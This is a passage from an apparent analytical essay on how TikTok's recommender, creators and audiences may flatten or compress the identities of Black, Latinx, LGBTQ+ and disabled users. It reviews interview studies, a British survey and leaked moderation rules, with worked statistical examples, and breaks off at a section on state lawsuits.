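Her choice makes sense for her, but it may disadvantage others. If many Black creators leave off a tag such as #BlackTikTok, the system has fewer labelled examples for learning what Black viewers with a particular interest enjoy. If they keep the tag, each may reach fewer people outside that group. The interviews don't measure either effect.

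Several creators said they had not changed themselves for views. A fitness creator preferred to grow slowly and believed people followed her because she was genuine. Creators who felt this way tended to be happier with TikTok. When the interviewers asked creators what they would post if they could ignore the algorithm, many said they would talk more freely or make "weirder things". One beauty creator would have kept the same subject but worried less about captions and posting times.

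Creators may also flatten their own identities by following what is broadly popular. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023), an analysis of ten videos, describes creators who tried to win back views with trending sounds and phrases such as "Girl Dinner". A recommender that favours trends could prompt this without stereotyping Black women, and could still make a Black creator's videos less distinctive.

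### Creator, audience and recommender

Williams and colleagues conclude that TikTok's algorithm favours stereotypes of Black women, such as the promiscuous "jezebel" and the loud, overbearing "sapphire". Their interviews can't establish this. They acknowledge that finding out what the algorithm does would require an audit, and they call for one. Their examples are more informative when sorted by who seems to do the reducing.

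| Who reduces | How it happens | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The creator | Plays up some parts of an identity and leaves out others | A non-binary creator looks more feminine on TikTok than offline |
| The audience | Rewards, ignores, mocks or reports a video | Viewers report family-friendly cosplay as nudity |
| The recommender | Shows one version more widely, or matches it to the wrong viewers | A student athlete's videos reach men who comment on her body |

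The case of the non-binary creator, who makes fashion videos, is closest to Walker and DeVito's original meaning of identity flattening. The creator "play[s] up femme" after noticing that TikTok promoted them more when they followed traditional ideas of femininity. Their reward is reach, whereas in a discussion group it would be acceptance by other members.

The cosplay creator has two accounts, one family-friendly and one for adults only. By her estimate, about 75% of the family-friendly account's audience are white women, who she says often flag her videos as inappropriate. The adult account's videos are more sexual, but its mostly male audience is less inclined to report her. If sexual content alone led to the reports, the adult account should get more of them. This suggests that the difference in audience matters, though viewers may also apply stricter standards to an account that presents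 itself as suitable for families.

Viewers can also reduce a creator's reach by reporting her videos to the platform. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* cites research on anti-trans users who falsely report queer videos to train the recommender against them. The targeted creator would see only that her views had fallen, and could easily blame the software instead of the users who reported her.

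The athlete's case is similarly ambiguous. She wanted to reach people interested in her life as a student and athlete, but felt that much of her content went to men interested in her body. The recommender chose those viewers, possibly because men had watched her earlier videos for longer. She sometimes felt pressure to appeal to these men to get more views. If she had done so, the recommender, the viewers and the athlete herself would all have contributed to flattening her identity.

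TikTok also influences creators through its creator fund, which pays those who have enough followers and views. The payments give creators a reason to repeat whatever attracts viewers, even if the recommender treats all their videos fairly.

### The hairstyle that gains views

The athlete said her followers "just love" her with blonde braids and lashes. She used to get only blonde braids, but had begun to try other looks. Suppose another creator in her position keeps the braids. Whether anyone has flattened her depends first on what she would wear if every style got the same number of views. If she would still choose blonde braids, she has given nothing up.

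If she would rather wear her natural hair but keeps the braids to get more views, she has flattened herself in Walker and DeVito's sense. This is true even if the braids don't affect her view count, because the definition depends on what she believes.

She could easily be mistaken. Suppose she has posted ten videos, five with braids and five without, and the hairstyle has no effect. The chance that her three most-viewed videos all have braids is

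$$\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{4}{9}\times\frac{3}{8}=\frac{1}{12}$$

She would also notice if all three lacked braids, so the chance of a striking pattern is 1 in 6. Most creators look at more than one feature. If she also considers her lashes, the background and the time of posting, and each splits her videos in half independently of the others, there is about a 52% chance that at least one of the four features shows such a pattern by luck.

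She can also draw the wrong conclusion from a real pattern. She may do her hair on days when she has more time, and those videos may also have better lighting and a better script. When the current-events creator described which of her videos did well, she mentioned a different background along with hair and lashes.

Her followers are also a biased sample, since many of them may have found her through videos with blonde braids and are likely to prefer that look. When she tries natural hair and gets fewer likes, she learns only what her existing followers like. A creator who had started with natural hair might have attracted different followers and drawn the opposite conclusion.

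### Viewers' taste or the ranking?

Suppose, finally, that she is right and the braids really do bring more views. That could be because viewers like them more or because the recommender favours them. The number of likes does not settle this, because it is the product of two things:

$$\text{likes}=\text{people shown the video}\times\text{share of them who like it}$$

If TikTok shows the natural-hair video to half as many people and the same share of them like it, the video gets half as many likes, and the difference seems to come from distribution. This comparison can still mislead, because the recommender also selects who sees each video.

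In a hypothetical example, a creator makes two versions of a video, one with blonde braids and one with natural hair. Each of 1,000 possible viewers sees one version. Among 800 of them, 20% would finish the braids version and 10% the natural-hair version. Among the other 200, the figures are 10% and 30%.

| How the feed distributes the two versions | Finish the braids version | Finish the natural-hair version | Total |
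|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees braids | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Each group sees the version it prefers | 160 | 60 | 220 |

A recommender that could tell the two groups apart would show each its preferred version and get more engagement. If it shows braids to everyone, the majority's taste doesn't explain what the other 200 people see. The ranking has removed a version of the creator that those 200 would have preferred.

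This could happen even though all the information comes from viewers. Vera and Ghosh cite Chen and Shi (2022), who describe how TikTok distributes videos in rounds. The system first scores a new video on features such as its text, topic and location, then pushes it to more feeds if it proves popular. Suppose the first round shows each version to a random sample of the 1,000 viewers, and at least 16% of them must finish a video for it to reach the next round. On average, 18% finish the braids version and 14% finish the natural-hair version. The natural-hair version would usually stop there, before the system had detected that one group likes it very much.

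In the bottom row of the table, the recommender represents every viewer accurately, and the natural-hair version still gets 60 finishes against 160. A creator who needs views to earn money has good reason to keep the braids. Creators can therefore feel pressure to flatten themselves even if the second premise is false and the signals lose nothing about an intersection. Their reports of that pressure may be accurate without being evidence of a fault in the recommender.

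TikTok could find out which situation applies by showing the two versions to viewers at random and recording which kinds of viewers finish each one. It could then check which version its normal ranking would have shown them. If viewers who prefer natural hair would mostly have been shown the version with braids, the ranking is causing the reduction. If they would have been shown the version with natural hair, and the creator drops it only because fewer viewers prefer it, the cause is the distribution of taste among viewers.

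Outsiders can run only weaker tests. One creator in the Williams study asked fellow creators to visit her page, and some couldn't see her videos even when they looked her up. Viewers' taste cannot explain this, because these creators were looking for her. The result suggests that something was hiding her videos, but not that the feed promoted one version of her over another.

A creator could also post the same video several times with #BlackTikTok and several times without it. Viewers would see almost the same post each time, so a consistent difference in reach would come mainly from how the system uses the tag. Williams and colleagues propose an audit using "sock puppets", accounts that researchers control. Some accounts could play every natural-hair video to the end and skip the others. If their feeds still filled up with wigs and blonde braids, their viewing behaviour could not be the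 reason, although a shortage of natural-hair videos might be.

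## Algorithmic identity compression: a study of Latinx TikTok users

Lutz and Aragon studied Latinx TikTok users in the United States ("Latinx" is a gender-neutral word for people with roots in Latin America). They proposed the term "algorithmic identity compression" for the way the feed treats people as members of one broad group. This may happen even to people who only watch and never post, who have little reason to simplify their identities on TikTok because they have no audience to please.

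The study defines algorithmic identity compression as the simplification, flattening and conflation of intersectional identities into a larger grouping. It attributes this compression to both an algorithmic system's features and existing social biases. The compression removes cultural detail that the system and its designers treat as unnecessary.

Identity flattening, as Walker and DeVito use the term, is something a person does to herself, whereas in compression the system leaves out parts of her identity, and she may never find out. For example, a Bolivian woman may get a feed full of Mexican videos even though she hasn't hidden that she is Bolivian. If she then starts making videos about tacos because nobody seems to see her videos about La Paz, she is flattening her identity in response to compression.

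### Who took part

Lutz and Aragon surveyed 59 people with roots in 14 countries, 39 of them with roots in Mexico. They then interviewed 19 of the respondents, aged 19 to 34, over Zoom. Eleven of the interviewees were Mexican or partly Mexican, and three identified as Afrolatino, meaning Latin American of African descent.

The table gives some of the survey results. The numbers of people are worked out from the published percentages.

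| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sees Spanish content in the feed | 91.5% | 54 |
| The feed makes them feel happy | 86% | 51 |
| Has seen violent content about Latinx people and culture | 53% | 31 |
| Has seen false information | 42% | 25 |
| Has Hispanic heritage but is not fully comfortable in Spanish | 22% | 13 |
| Does not feel represented at all by the feed | 10% | 6 |

Most participants liked their feeds. One survey respondent had learned about their culture's history there and found new books and recipes, and a Brazilian interviewee said seeing samba gave him a sense of belonging. One woman of Indigenous descent saw many Indigenous videos and said they meant a lot to her. But 10% of respondents, particularly Indigenous and Afrolatino ones, almost never saw Latinx people of their own race. An average over all 59 respondents can look good even when the feed consistently fails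 a few of them in the same way. Enjoyment is also a poor measure of whether a feed reflects someone's identity, since a person can enjoy football and cooking videos that have nothing to do with her background.

The recruitment rules probably made the results more positive. Participants had to have Latinx content in their feeds, which excluded Latinx users whose feeds showed none. Lutz and Aragon also recruited through personal networks and by messaging TikTok users who called themselves Latinx in their profiles. They acknowledge that people with good experiences of TikTok may have been more likely to volunteer. The 86% is therefore probably too high for Latinx users in general, and the 10% too low. The recruitment rules may also have raised the figure for Spanish content.

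Lutz and Aragon write that "23% of participants, who identify as LGBT+," do not see Latinx people who share their sexuality. This could mean 23% of all 59 respondents or 23% of the LGBT+ respondents, whose number they do not give. The second reading seems more likely because no whole number out of 59 rounds to 23%. Thirteen respondents would be 22% and fourteen would be 24%, whereas three out of 13 LGBT+ respondents, for example, would be 23%. The other percentages in the table all match a whole number out of 59. A rounding error could also explain the figure, but it is risky to cite it as nearly a quarter of Latinx users.

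### Ranking faces and videos

During the interviews, each participant chose one of their identities, such as Mexican, and ranked pictures of people from most to least representative of it on a diamond-shaped grid, which had room for only 12 of the 20 faces. They then ranked nine short videos on a grid with nine places. Lutz and Aragon used the rankings to get people talking about race and stereotypes without asking to see their private feeds, and analysed only the conversations.

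Sixteen of the 19 participants sorted the faces partly by facial features and hair. Everyone agreed that any of the people pictured could share their identity, but they left out faces they saw as Black or Afrolatino more often than other faces. One Mexican man said that he knew there were Black Mexicans but that stereotypes kept people from realising it.

Lutz and Aragon collected the material by entering the name of each identity on TikTok's search page. The exercise therefore shows how participants pictured a typical Mexican or Cuban, which they could have learned from television or at school, not what their feeds contained. Lutz and Aragon suggest that if Latinx viewers see Afrolatino creators as less typical and engage with them less, the recommender may show those creators to fewer Latinx viewers. The recommender would then be measuring the viewers' bias correctly and passing it on.

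The three Afrolatino interviewees gave more direct evidence about feeds. They said they had to search for Afrolatino videos because TikTok recommended those videos less often. Three people are too few to estimate how common this is, and their experience could have several causes, including a shortage of such videos. But their account matches what the Black student said about gay TikTok.

### Is Mexican the default?

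Many interviewees described Mexicans as the "default Latino" in the United States, both on TikTok and elsewhere. People outside the community had mistaken several non-Mexican interviewees for Mexican. Being the default also disadvantaged Mexican interviewees, six of whom felt that outsiders associated Mexicans in particular with being undocumented or uneducated.

A recommender could acquire this default innocently. Mexican Americans are by far the largest Latino group in the country, so a system that has only the information that a new user likes Latino videos will be right more often if it tries Mexican ones first. The important question is whether it changes its recommendations after a Bolivian user skips a few of them.

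Lutz and Aragon write that participants mostly believed TikTok had categorised them only as Latinx, except for the Mexicans, who felt it knew they were Mexican. Their counts don't clearly support this. Thirteen of the 19 interviewees thought TikTok had data about their ethnicity, including seven of the 11 Mexicans and six of the eight others, so the others were at least as likely to think so. Some of them may have meant only that TikTok knew they were Latino, in which case the count doesn't measure whether they thought it knew their nationality. Nobody checked the participants' beliefs against TikTok's data.

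Some feeds seemed to reflect much finer differences. One Mexican American woman got Peruvian videos, which she put down to her Peruvian partner, and Guatemalan ones, which she put down to a close friend. A woman who identified as Tejana, or Mexican American from Texas, got suggestions for people whose surroundings she recognised at once as Texan. She thought TikTok might be tracking her location, but she lived in Philadelphia, so TikTok may have inferred the connection to Texas from her viewing habits or contacts.

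### One language label per video

The same woman was frustrated by videos in fast Spanish, because she speaks only a little. Lutz and Aragon report that 18 of the 19 interviewees got content in both Spanish and English, but the number can be at most 17, because they also report that the two interviewees who did not speak English had seen no English content. Only two interviewees remembered TikTok asking whether they knew Spanish. In the survey, 13 respondents were not comfortable in Spanish, and another 7% of respondents had no Hispanic heritage, since their families came from Brazil, Aruba or Jamaica.

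Some interviewees felt that Spanish united the community, while others felt like impostors for not speaking it well. A few pointed out that it was itself a colonial language. Some parents had chosen not to teach their children Spanish, to protect them from discrimination.

Lutz and Aragon call the first of their three proposed mechanisms "singleton video codecs". A codec is normally a program that encodes video, but they mean that TikTok labels each video with a single language. A video that moves between English and Spanish, as people in many Latinx families do, would then count as only English or only Spanish. A video in an Indigenous language might get no label, or the wrong one, and not reach the people who speak it. They cite TikTok's codebook for outside researchers, but it cannot show how the recommender itself uses language.

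A single label could lose information about a viewer, but it doesn't explain why someone who prefers English would get Spanish videos. The system must also have treated her as preferring Spanish, or not used language when it chose the videos. If it had combined an accurate label with her phone's English setting, she would have seen less Spanish.

A simpler explanation is that the system relies on what similar users did. Most social media recommenders work this way, according to *Recommended Selves* (2026). All 19 interviewees deliberately liked Latinx videos and followed Latinx creators, and many of those creators' other fans presumably speak Spanish.

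Suppose that 70% of the users most similar to the woman in Philadelphia are fluent in Spanish, and that 40% of fluent speakers finish a certain Spanish comedy clip, compared with 5% of everyone else. The system would predict a chance of

$$0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.05\approx0.30$$

that she finishes it. The clip would rank above an English one with a 25% chance, although her real chance is 5%. No language label is involved, and the mistake would shrink if the system gave more weight to her own habit of skipping such clips.

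YouTube has only one option for automatic captions in Spanish, a language with official status in 21 countries. Jimenez and Kern (*Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, 2026) compared captions for men and women from different regions and found that caption quality differed systematically by dialect. If TikTok identifies language from the soundtrack, as Lutz and Aragon think likely, it could make similar errors. But captioning differs from recommending, and a badly captioned video can still reach the right viewers.

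### Fourteen places in one caption

In the second mechanism, creators pile up hashtags. Lutz and Aragon reproduce a caption that begins "Es que los latinos somos", roughly "It's just that we Latinos are". The creator then tags 14 countries and territories, from Honduras to Uruguay, with Mexico tagged twice, and adds #latinos and several tags meant to get the video into more feeds. Another example, a video about Mexican Americans, is tagged with more than ten countries.

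Such piles of hashtags harm small groups more than large ones. Suppose 20,000 videos about Mexico are tagged #mexico and 200 about Bolivia are tagged #bolivia. Creators then add both tags to 800 videos about Mexican American life. #mexico barely changes, but four in five #bolivia videos are now about Mexican Americans. A system that relied on the tag would show those videos to Bolivians, who might conclude that TikTok treats everyone as Mexican.

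A model that learns from combinations of tags could avoid this, because a video tagged only #bolivia is easy to distinguish from one that also lists 13 other places. It could also learn that people who finish videos about La Paz don't finish the generic ones. It isn't known whether TikTok's model does either, so the long lists of tags are evidence that the input is muddled, but not yet that the feed is.

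Creators add the tags themselves, so the merging begins before the software has processed anything. The platform shares some of the responsibility, because they tag in the hope of getting more views. This makes the boundary between compression and self-flattening less clear than the definition suggests. A Mexican American creator who tags 14 places to reach more people blurs her own identity and also makes #bolivia less useful to Bolivians.

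In *From Platform Migration to Cultural Integration*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that many users of the Chinese app RedNote seemed to treat two hashtags with different meanings as synonyms. American TikTok users brought the tag #wlw ("women loving women") to RedNote when a threatened ban drove them there in January 2025. It covers bisexual and pansexual women as well as lesbians, whereas the local tag #le refers only to lesbians. Of 201 popular #wlw posts from that month, 120 used both tags. The researchers searched from new accounts to keep personalised recommendations out of the sample.

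They warn that as #wlw broadens to include feminism and women in general, it may hide bisexual, pansexual and transgender people. The evidence is thin so far, since only seven of the 217 posts they collected in April were about feminism. Some users had the opposite experience. One pansexual user felt welcome under the broader #wlw tag in a way she had not under the lesbian tags.

### Trends that reward stereotypes

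The third mechanism is that trending videos and sounds spread stereotypes. The main example is the "Hot Cheeto Girl", a stock character in comedy skits who is named after a spicy snack and portrayed as a loud, rude and stupid Latina. TikTok makes it easy to copy a popular skit or reuse its sound. This gives creators who need views, including Latinx creators, a reason to make their own versions, and each version adds to the trend.

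Every interviewee who discussed the skit in the exercise disliked it, and some had seen similar ones in their own feeds. One woman felt that such stereotypes had kept people at school from taking her seriously. Seven interviewees described unwelcome interruptions to feeds they otherwise enjoyed, including stereotyped humour, distressing news and Spanish they had not asked for. They suspected that shared hashtags had brought the stereotypes into their feeds.

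The interviewees were more divided about videos of Latino men doing manual work. The videos reminded seven interviewees of their fathers or other people they loved. The line "we're not all construction workers", which gave the paper its title, comes from a Mexican woman in Texas who was defending these images. She took pride in manual labour and would never consider it an insult, but she was also glad that more Hispanic people were getting degrees. A man in Seattle shared her pride but worried that this portrayal could stop people from believing they could do anything else.

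Stereotypes fit the idea of compression less well than the other two mechanisms. Merging Bolivians into "Latino" removes information, whereas the Hot Cheeto Girl stereotype adds false information. More detailed labels would not stop a recommender from showing the skit. With a perfect record of a viewer's nationality, race and language, it could still show it to her if people like her tended to watch to the end, even in irritation.

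### How well does the image analogy work?

Lutz and Aragon use the word "compression" by analogy with image compression, which shrinks a file so that it loads faster. Lossy methods discard detail that nobody can restore from the smaller file. Lutz and Aragon argue that platforms similarly accept the loss of cultural detail in exchange for fast delivery and revenue, and that the threshold for acceptable quality is very low for marginalised people.

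With an image, anyone who has both versions can calculate the loss. A common measure is the average squared difference between them,

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the original, $\hat{x}_i$ is its brightness after compression and $n$ is the number of pixels. To apply this to identity, one has to decide what the original is.

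The original could be the record of what a user has watched, liked and skipped. An embedding is a compressed version of that record, and engineers can measure how much worse their predictions become when they shorten the embedding. But the original could also be the woman's own understanding of who she is, which seems closer to what Lutz and Aragon have in mind. TikTok never had access to that understanding. If she has never come across a video in Quechua, nothing in her record may indicate that her grandmother speaks it, so the system never had this fact to discard. Keeping more detail from the record would not help her, but showing her a Quechua video might.

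The interviews show what one set of broad categories leaves out of people's own descriptions, although these categories come from the US census and not from TikTok. Nine of the 19 interviewees chose "White" when asked which census category they use. When asked to describe their race in their own terms, only two of those nine included the word "white", and the others gave answers such as "Mexican" or "Mestizo, Latino". One woman puts "white" on forms because people have told her to.

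It is harder to tell who is responsible in a recommender. Lutz and Aragon ask who sets the threshold and point out that few Latinx people hold technical jobs. But engineers can disadvantage a small group without setting a threshold for it, by choosing the model with the best average accuracy. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that maximising average accuracy is not neutral because it tends to put the majority's needs first.

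Suppose one model makes wrong predictions 10% of the time for 950 majority users and 40% of the time for 50 minority users, while another is wrong 12% of the time for the majority and 20% for the minority. The first has a lower average error (11.5% versus 12.4%), so a company that looks only at the average will choose it. Latinx engineers might be quicker to notice the 40% error rate, but they would also need the authority to change how the company compares its models.

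The comparison with lossy image compression also makes the damage sound more permanent than it has to be. Someone who has only the compressed file can't recover the original image, but a platform that keeps its viewing records can use them to train a more detailed model later.

All recommenders have to simplify, so a useful concept of compression must distinguish harmful simplification from the ordinary kind. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) suggests that compression is acceptable if the system has a limited scope, its makers document their reasons and keep a record of known alternatives and disagreement, and the people affected can appeal the result or have it revised. TikTok's feed does badly on the last condition. Users can reject videos or reset their feeds, but they can't look up whether the system has grouped them as Mexican, let alone correct it. These conditions concern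 fair procedure, so a system could meet all of them and still send a Bolivian viewer nothing from Bolivia.

### Use of the concept since 2024

The mechanisms remain hypotheses because Lutz and Aragon inferred them from interviews, captions and public documentation. They did not test whether changing a video's language label or hashtags changed who saw it. They suggested that others apply the concept to more groups, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of it. The term does not appear in any of the later titles on Lutz's publication list from early 2026. Related work has also used other terms, such as the "algorithmic monoliths" of Williams and colleagues.

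Souza, Lutz and Turner (2025) examined feeds directly in *Mediating The Marginal*. They set up an Instagram account that followed only the #gay and #instagay feeds and engaged with posts there. Posts showing people with darker skin had higher engagement than posts showing people with lighter skin, but Instagram promoted them less.

On Instagram, posts by darker-skinned people drew a stronger response but were still promoted less. This fits poorly with Lutz and Aragon's suggestion that the recommender shows Afrolatino creators less because viewers respond to them less. Posts by darker-skinned people may have had to do better than others before Instagram would show them at all, which would raise the average engagement of those that were shown. Or they may have reached a smaller audience that liked them more. These explanations would call for different remedies, and data from one test account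 cannot show which is right.

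## Exclusion and suppression of LGBT+ and other marginalised users

Reducing identities to broad categories gives viewers the wrong videos. Many LGBTQ+ people on TikTok also complain that the platform hides the videos they post. This is harder to check because viewers can look at their own feeds, but creators can see only how many views a video got, not which feeds it never reached.

Simpson and Semaan heard both complaints in their interviews and use the term "algorithmic exclusion" for the ways in which algorithms "construct and reconstruct exclusionary structures", within one system or across society. Reagle, in *TikTok*, a set of course notes that covers the study, says this can happen when a platform removes people's posts or doesn't share them, and when it shows people unwelcome stereotypes and personalities. The first affects people as creators and the second as viewers, so either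 can happen without the other. For example, a trans man's videos might reach nobody even though his own feed is full of good videos by other trans men.

The same feed also supported the participants. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that one bisexual woman who had struggled with her identity found validation in interacting with TikTok's LGBTQ community. Simpson and Semaan explain such experiences with the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea of "ontological security", which holds that people feel more secure about their existence when they can routinely live out an identity and see parts of it in others. A bisexual woman who knows no other bisexual women may get some of this security from a feed.

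That reliance also makes a bad feed more hurtful. Some of TikTok's actions made participants feel that their identities were "not as worthy of being seen" by the community they imagined they belonged to. They also found it hard to relax because they believed that one stray click, or a few seconds too long on the wrong video, could change their feed.

The Indigenous participant got videos of people appropriating her culture alongside the Native videos she enjoyed. Her case doesn't fit compression or hiding very well, because TikTok hadn't treated her as a member of some larger group or withheld the videos she wanted. Perhaps the two kinds of video shared hashtags, sounds and part of their audience, so a recommender learning from these signals placed them close together. The signals may have captured only what a video was about, when she cared about who was in it.

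### Identity Strainer Theory

Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users and distinguished two kinds of identity. A person identity is what makes someone a particular individual, such as being a keen baker with a dry sense of humour. A social identity is membership of a group. Participants thought that tailoring a feed to their person identities could do harm. More seriously, they believed that the algorithm actively suppressed content related to marginalised groups defined by race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, and political or social justice affiliation.

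Karizat and colleagues named this belief the Identity Strainer Theory, in which a strainer lets some identities through to people's feeds and catches others. Their interviews can show that users believe this, but not that TikTok actually filters identities this way.

A related concept is "algorithmic privilege", which users have if their identity puts them in a position to benefit from algorithms. Users without it suffer "algorithmic representational harm" if the algorithm subjects them to "symbolic annihilation", an older term from media research for leaving a group out or belittling it. Both concepts assume that the algorithm actually favours some identities. Even if it didn't, users who believed they lacked algorithmic privilege might still post less or feel unwelcome.

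For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from marginalised groups who had all lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Their theories about moderation often began with a removal that clashed with their idea of what the platform was for. The removal gave them a worse opinion of the platform, which shaped how they explained the removal, and that explanation lowered their opinion further.

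Mayworm and colleagues think platforms should use these folk theories to find faults in their moderation, and they have a point, since the people whose posts disappear may notice a fault first. But they acknowledge that the theories can be inaccurate. A false theory could gain strength in the same way as a true one, particularly since people also draw on articles and other users' stories.

### A survey of 627 British users

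In *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2025) surveyed a larger group. They recruited British adults through a paid survey site in 2023 and 2024, kept only those who had posted on TikTok, and dropped about a quarter for failing at least one attention check. The remaining 627 people answered questions about removal, where TikTok takes a video down, and suppression, where the video stays up but reaches fewer people.

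Neither experience was common: after weighting, 12.8% of respondents reported a removal and 14.1% reported suppression. The rates varied between groups, and those for ethnic groups were as follows.

| Ethnic group | Respondents | Reported removal | Reported suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 511 | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Black | 45 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Asian | 45 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 28.6% | 33.3% |

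Black and Asian respondents reported removal about as often as white respondents but suppression more often. Users are usually notified of a removal, but they have to infer suppression, mostly from low view counts. The questionnaire itself gave very few views as an example of a possible sign of suppression. TikTok may therefore suppress people of colour more, or people of colour may be quicker to suspect suppression when a video does badly. Ungless and colleagues take no position on which explanation is right, but they raise the possibility that TikTok prefers suppression to removal for marginalised creators because suppression is harder to prove.

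The clearest difference was for disability. The survey included 73 disabled people. Their odds of reporting removal were 2.3 times those of other respondents with the same gender and sexuality, and their odds of reporting suppression were 2.7 times as high. They also posted more on subjects that TikTok might consider controversial, but this did not account for the difference.

Non-binary respondents reported both removal and suppression significantly more often than women, though there were only 24 of them. Trans respondents did not differ significantly from others, but the test had little chance of finding a difference. The published figures imply that 5 of the 20 trans respondents (25%) reported suppression, compared with about 14% of the rest.

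Among bisexual respondents, 22% reported a removal, compared with 11.5% of straight respondents and under 5% of gay respondents. Bisexual people's more controversial posts seemed to explain the gap with straight people. Once the researchers accounted for such posts, the gap with gay people was no longer statistically significant ($p=0.084$), but it did not clearly disappear. Ungless and colleagues suggest that bisexual videos may fall outside the norm for queer content on TikTok, and connect this with Simpson and Semaan's finding that TikTok pigeonholed users into conventional queer identities. They also warn that the comparison needs more research. Only two gay respondents reported a removal, and the researchers ran dozens of tests, some of which would probably reach significance by chance.

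### Did the survey test combinations of identities?

It did, to a limited extent. Ungless and colleagues fitted a model with a separate effect for each identity and offered it pairs of identities as well. An automatic procedure then kept the terms that improved the model. For removal, the result was

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-0.766-1.458\,m-0.883\,s-0.850\,d+2.223\,ms$$

Here $p$ is the chance that someone reports a removal, $m$ is 1 for men, $s$ is 1 for straight people and $d$ is 1 for people without a disability. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term applies only to straight men. For people without a disability, the formula gives these chances:

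| | Not straight | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people | 17% | 8% |
| Men | 4% | 15% |

Being straight is associated with half the rate of removal among women and non-binary people but more than three times the rate among men, so no single figure for the effect of being straight could describe both groups. The model for suppression shows a similar but weaker pattern.

In this sense the results support the idea of intersectionality, although straight men are one of the combinations with a high rate. TikTok may have had good reason to remove their videos. Half the men who reported a removal said the video included content some people might find offensive. Men posted such content far more often than women (30% against 12%), which entirely explained why more of their content was removed. Similarly, an earlier survey of several platforms, which Ungless and colleagues discuss,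 found that conservative users often had posts removed that broke the rules, while Black and trans users lost posts about their own experiences that didn't.

The figure of 4% for men who are not straight may partly reflect the difference between gay and bisexual people. If most of the gay respondents were men and most of the bisexual ones were women, the model would attribute some of the effect of sexuality to gender. It cannot separate the two effects because it treats gay, bisexual and asexual people as one group, as it does everyone who is not white. A survey, like a recommender, can miss differences at an intersection because it has too little data on small groups.

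The procedure kept no combination of ethnicity with sexuality, but this is weak evidence about people who are both Black and gay or bisexual. About a quarter of the sample was not straight. If the same was true of the 45 Black respondents, about 11 people belonged to both groups. At the average rate, one or two of them would report suppression. At twice that rate, the expected number would be three, and hardly any test could tell these results apart.

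Together, these identities were poor predictors of who would report censorship. The $R^2$ was 0.05 for removal and 0.06 for suppression, where 0 means identity didn't help prediction at all and 1 means perfect prediction. A small group could still face a serious problem despite these low figures, since 73 disabled people can't account for much of the variation among 627 people. But the figures are evidence against the view that identity largely decides whose videos TikTok restricts.

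Respondents' beliefs about censorship did not closely match their experience. Non-binary respondents agreed more strongly than men that TikTok's algorithm censors content about social justice, but none of them reported having such a post removed. When asked why TikTok might remove content that breaks no rule, respondents agreed most strongly that other users had reported it.

### What TikTok instructed its moderators to do

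At least part of the strainer theory was true in 2019. That December, Köver and Reuter published leaked TikTok moderation rules in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, on the German news site Netzpolitik. TikTok had instructed moderators to limit the reach of people it considered vulnerable to bullying because of their "physical or mental condition".

TikTok moderators marked videos of disabled people as "Risk 4", which made the videos visible only in the country where they were uploaded. For a German user, this reduced the possible audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. For users TikTok considered especially vulnerable, a mark called "Auto R" removed their videos from the For You feed once they passed a certain number of views. The rules gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Moderators had about half a minute to decide, often from a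 15-second clip. A source inside the company told journalists that moderators found the rules confusing.

TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos got the "Auto R" mark whatever they contained. Some had written "Autist" in their profiles or used the hashtag #disability. Others were fat, and a striking number displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary. One user on the list, a kindergarten worker named Annika who posted dance videos, learned about it from the journalists. She had received hateful comments for two or three months after two of her videos went viral, but she said her new audience had made her stronger.

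A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had chosen the rules "at the beginning" to reduce bullying, had never meant them to last, and had replaced them with more nuanced ones. According to the documents, the original rules were still in force in September 2019. Köver and Reuter's source said that staff had repeatedly objected to them and that decision-makers in China had dismissed the objections.

Three months later, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* revealed a second set of rules with a different purpose. Moderators were to keep videos out of new users' For You feeds if the person in them had an "abnormal body shape", "too many wrinkles", an obvious beer belly or other supposed flaws. They were also to exclude videos filmed in slums, rural fields or a home with a crack in the wall, though beautiful countryside was acceptable. The stated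 reason was that such videos could lower the share of new users who stayed on the app.

TikTok told The Intercept that these rules were also an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying, and were no longer in use when the journalists obtained them. The document mentions new users and growth but not bullying. The Intercept's sources said the rules applied until at least late 2019.

These documents closely match the beliefs that Karizat and colleagues recorded. Their interviewees believed that TikTok suppressed people for their body size, appearance, disability, class and LGBTQ identity, and the leaks contain a rule or a list of accounts for each of these. The Intercept also published rules against various kinds of political speech in live streams. Race is the only item on the interviewees' list for which neither leak contains an explicit rule.

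The interviews and the leaks can't count as independent evidence. Users may have noticed the effects of the rules themselves, or they may have read about them, since the leaks appeared well over a year before Karizat and colleagues published their interviews and news coverage had been wide. Simpson and Semaan also mention recent press reports about the suppression of LGBTQ+ users.

The leaks also describe manual filtering, in which moderators watched a video, made a judgement about the person in it and applied a mark. Changing the moderators' instructions would be enough to stop this, which makes it quite different from a recommender that learns by itself to show fewer disabled people.

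### "Not attractive subjects"

A later disclosure, about the recommender itself, came from lawsuits that 14 American attorneys general filed against TikTok in October 2024 over harm to young people. The states blacked out much of the evidence because they had signed confidentiality agreements, but anyone could read the blacked-out text in Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting it. After a local radio station published excerpts, a judge sealed the whole complaint at the attorney general's request.

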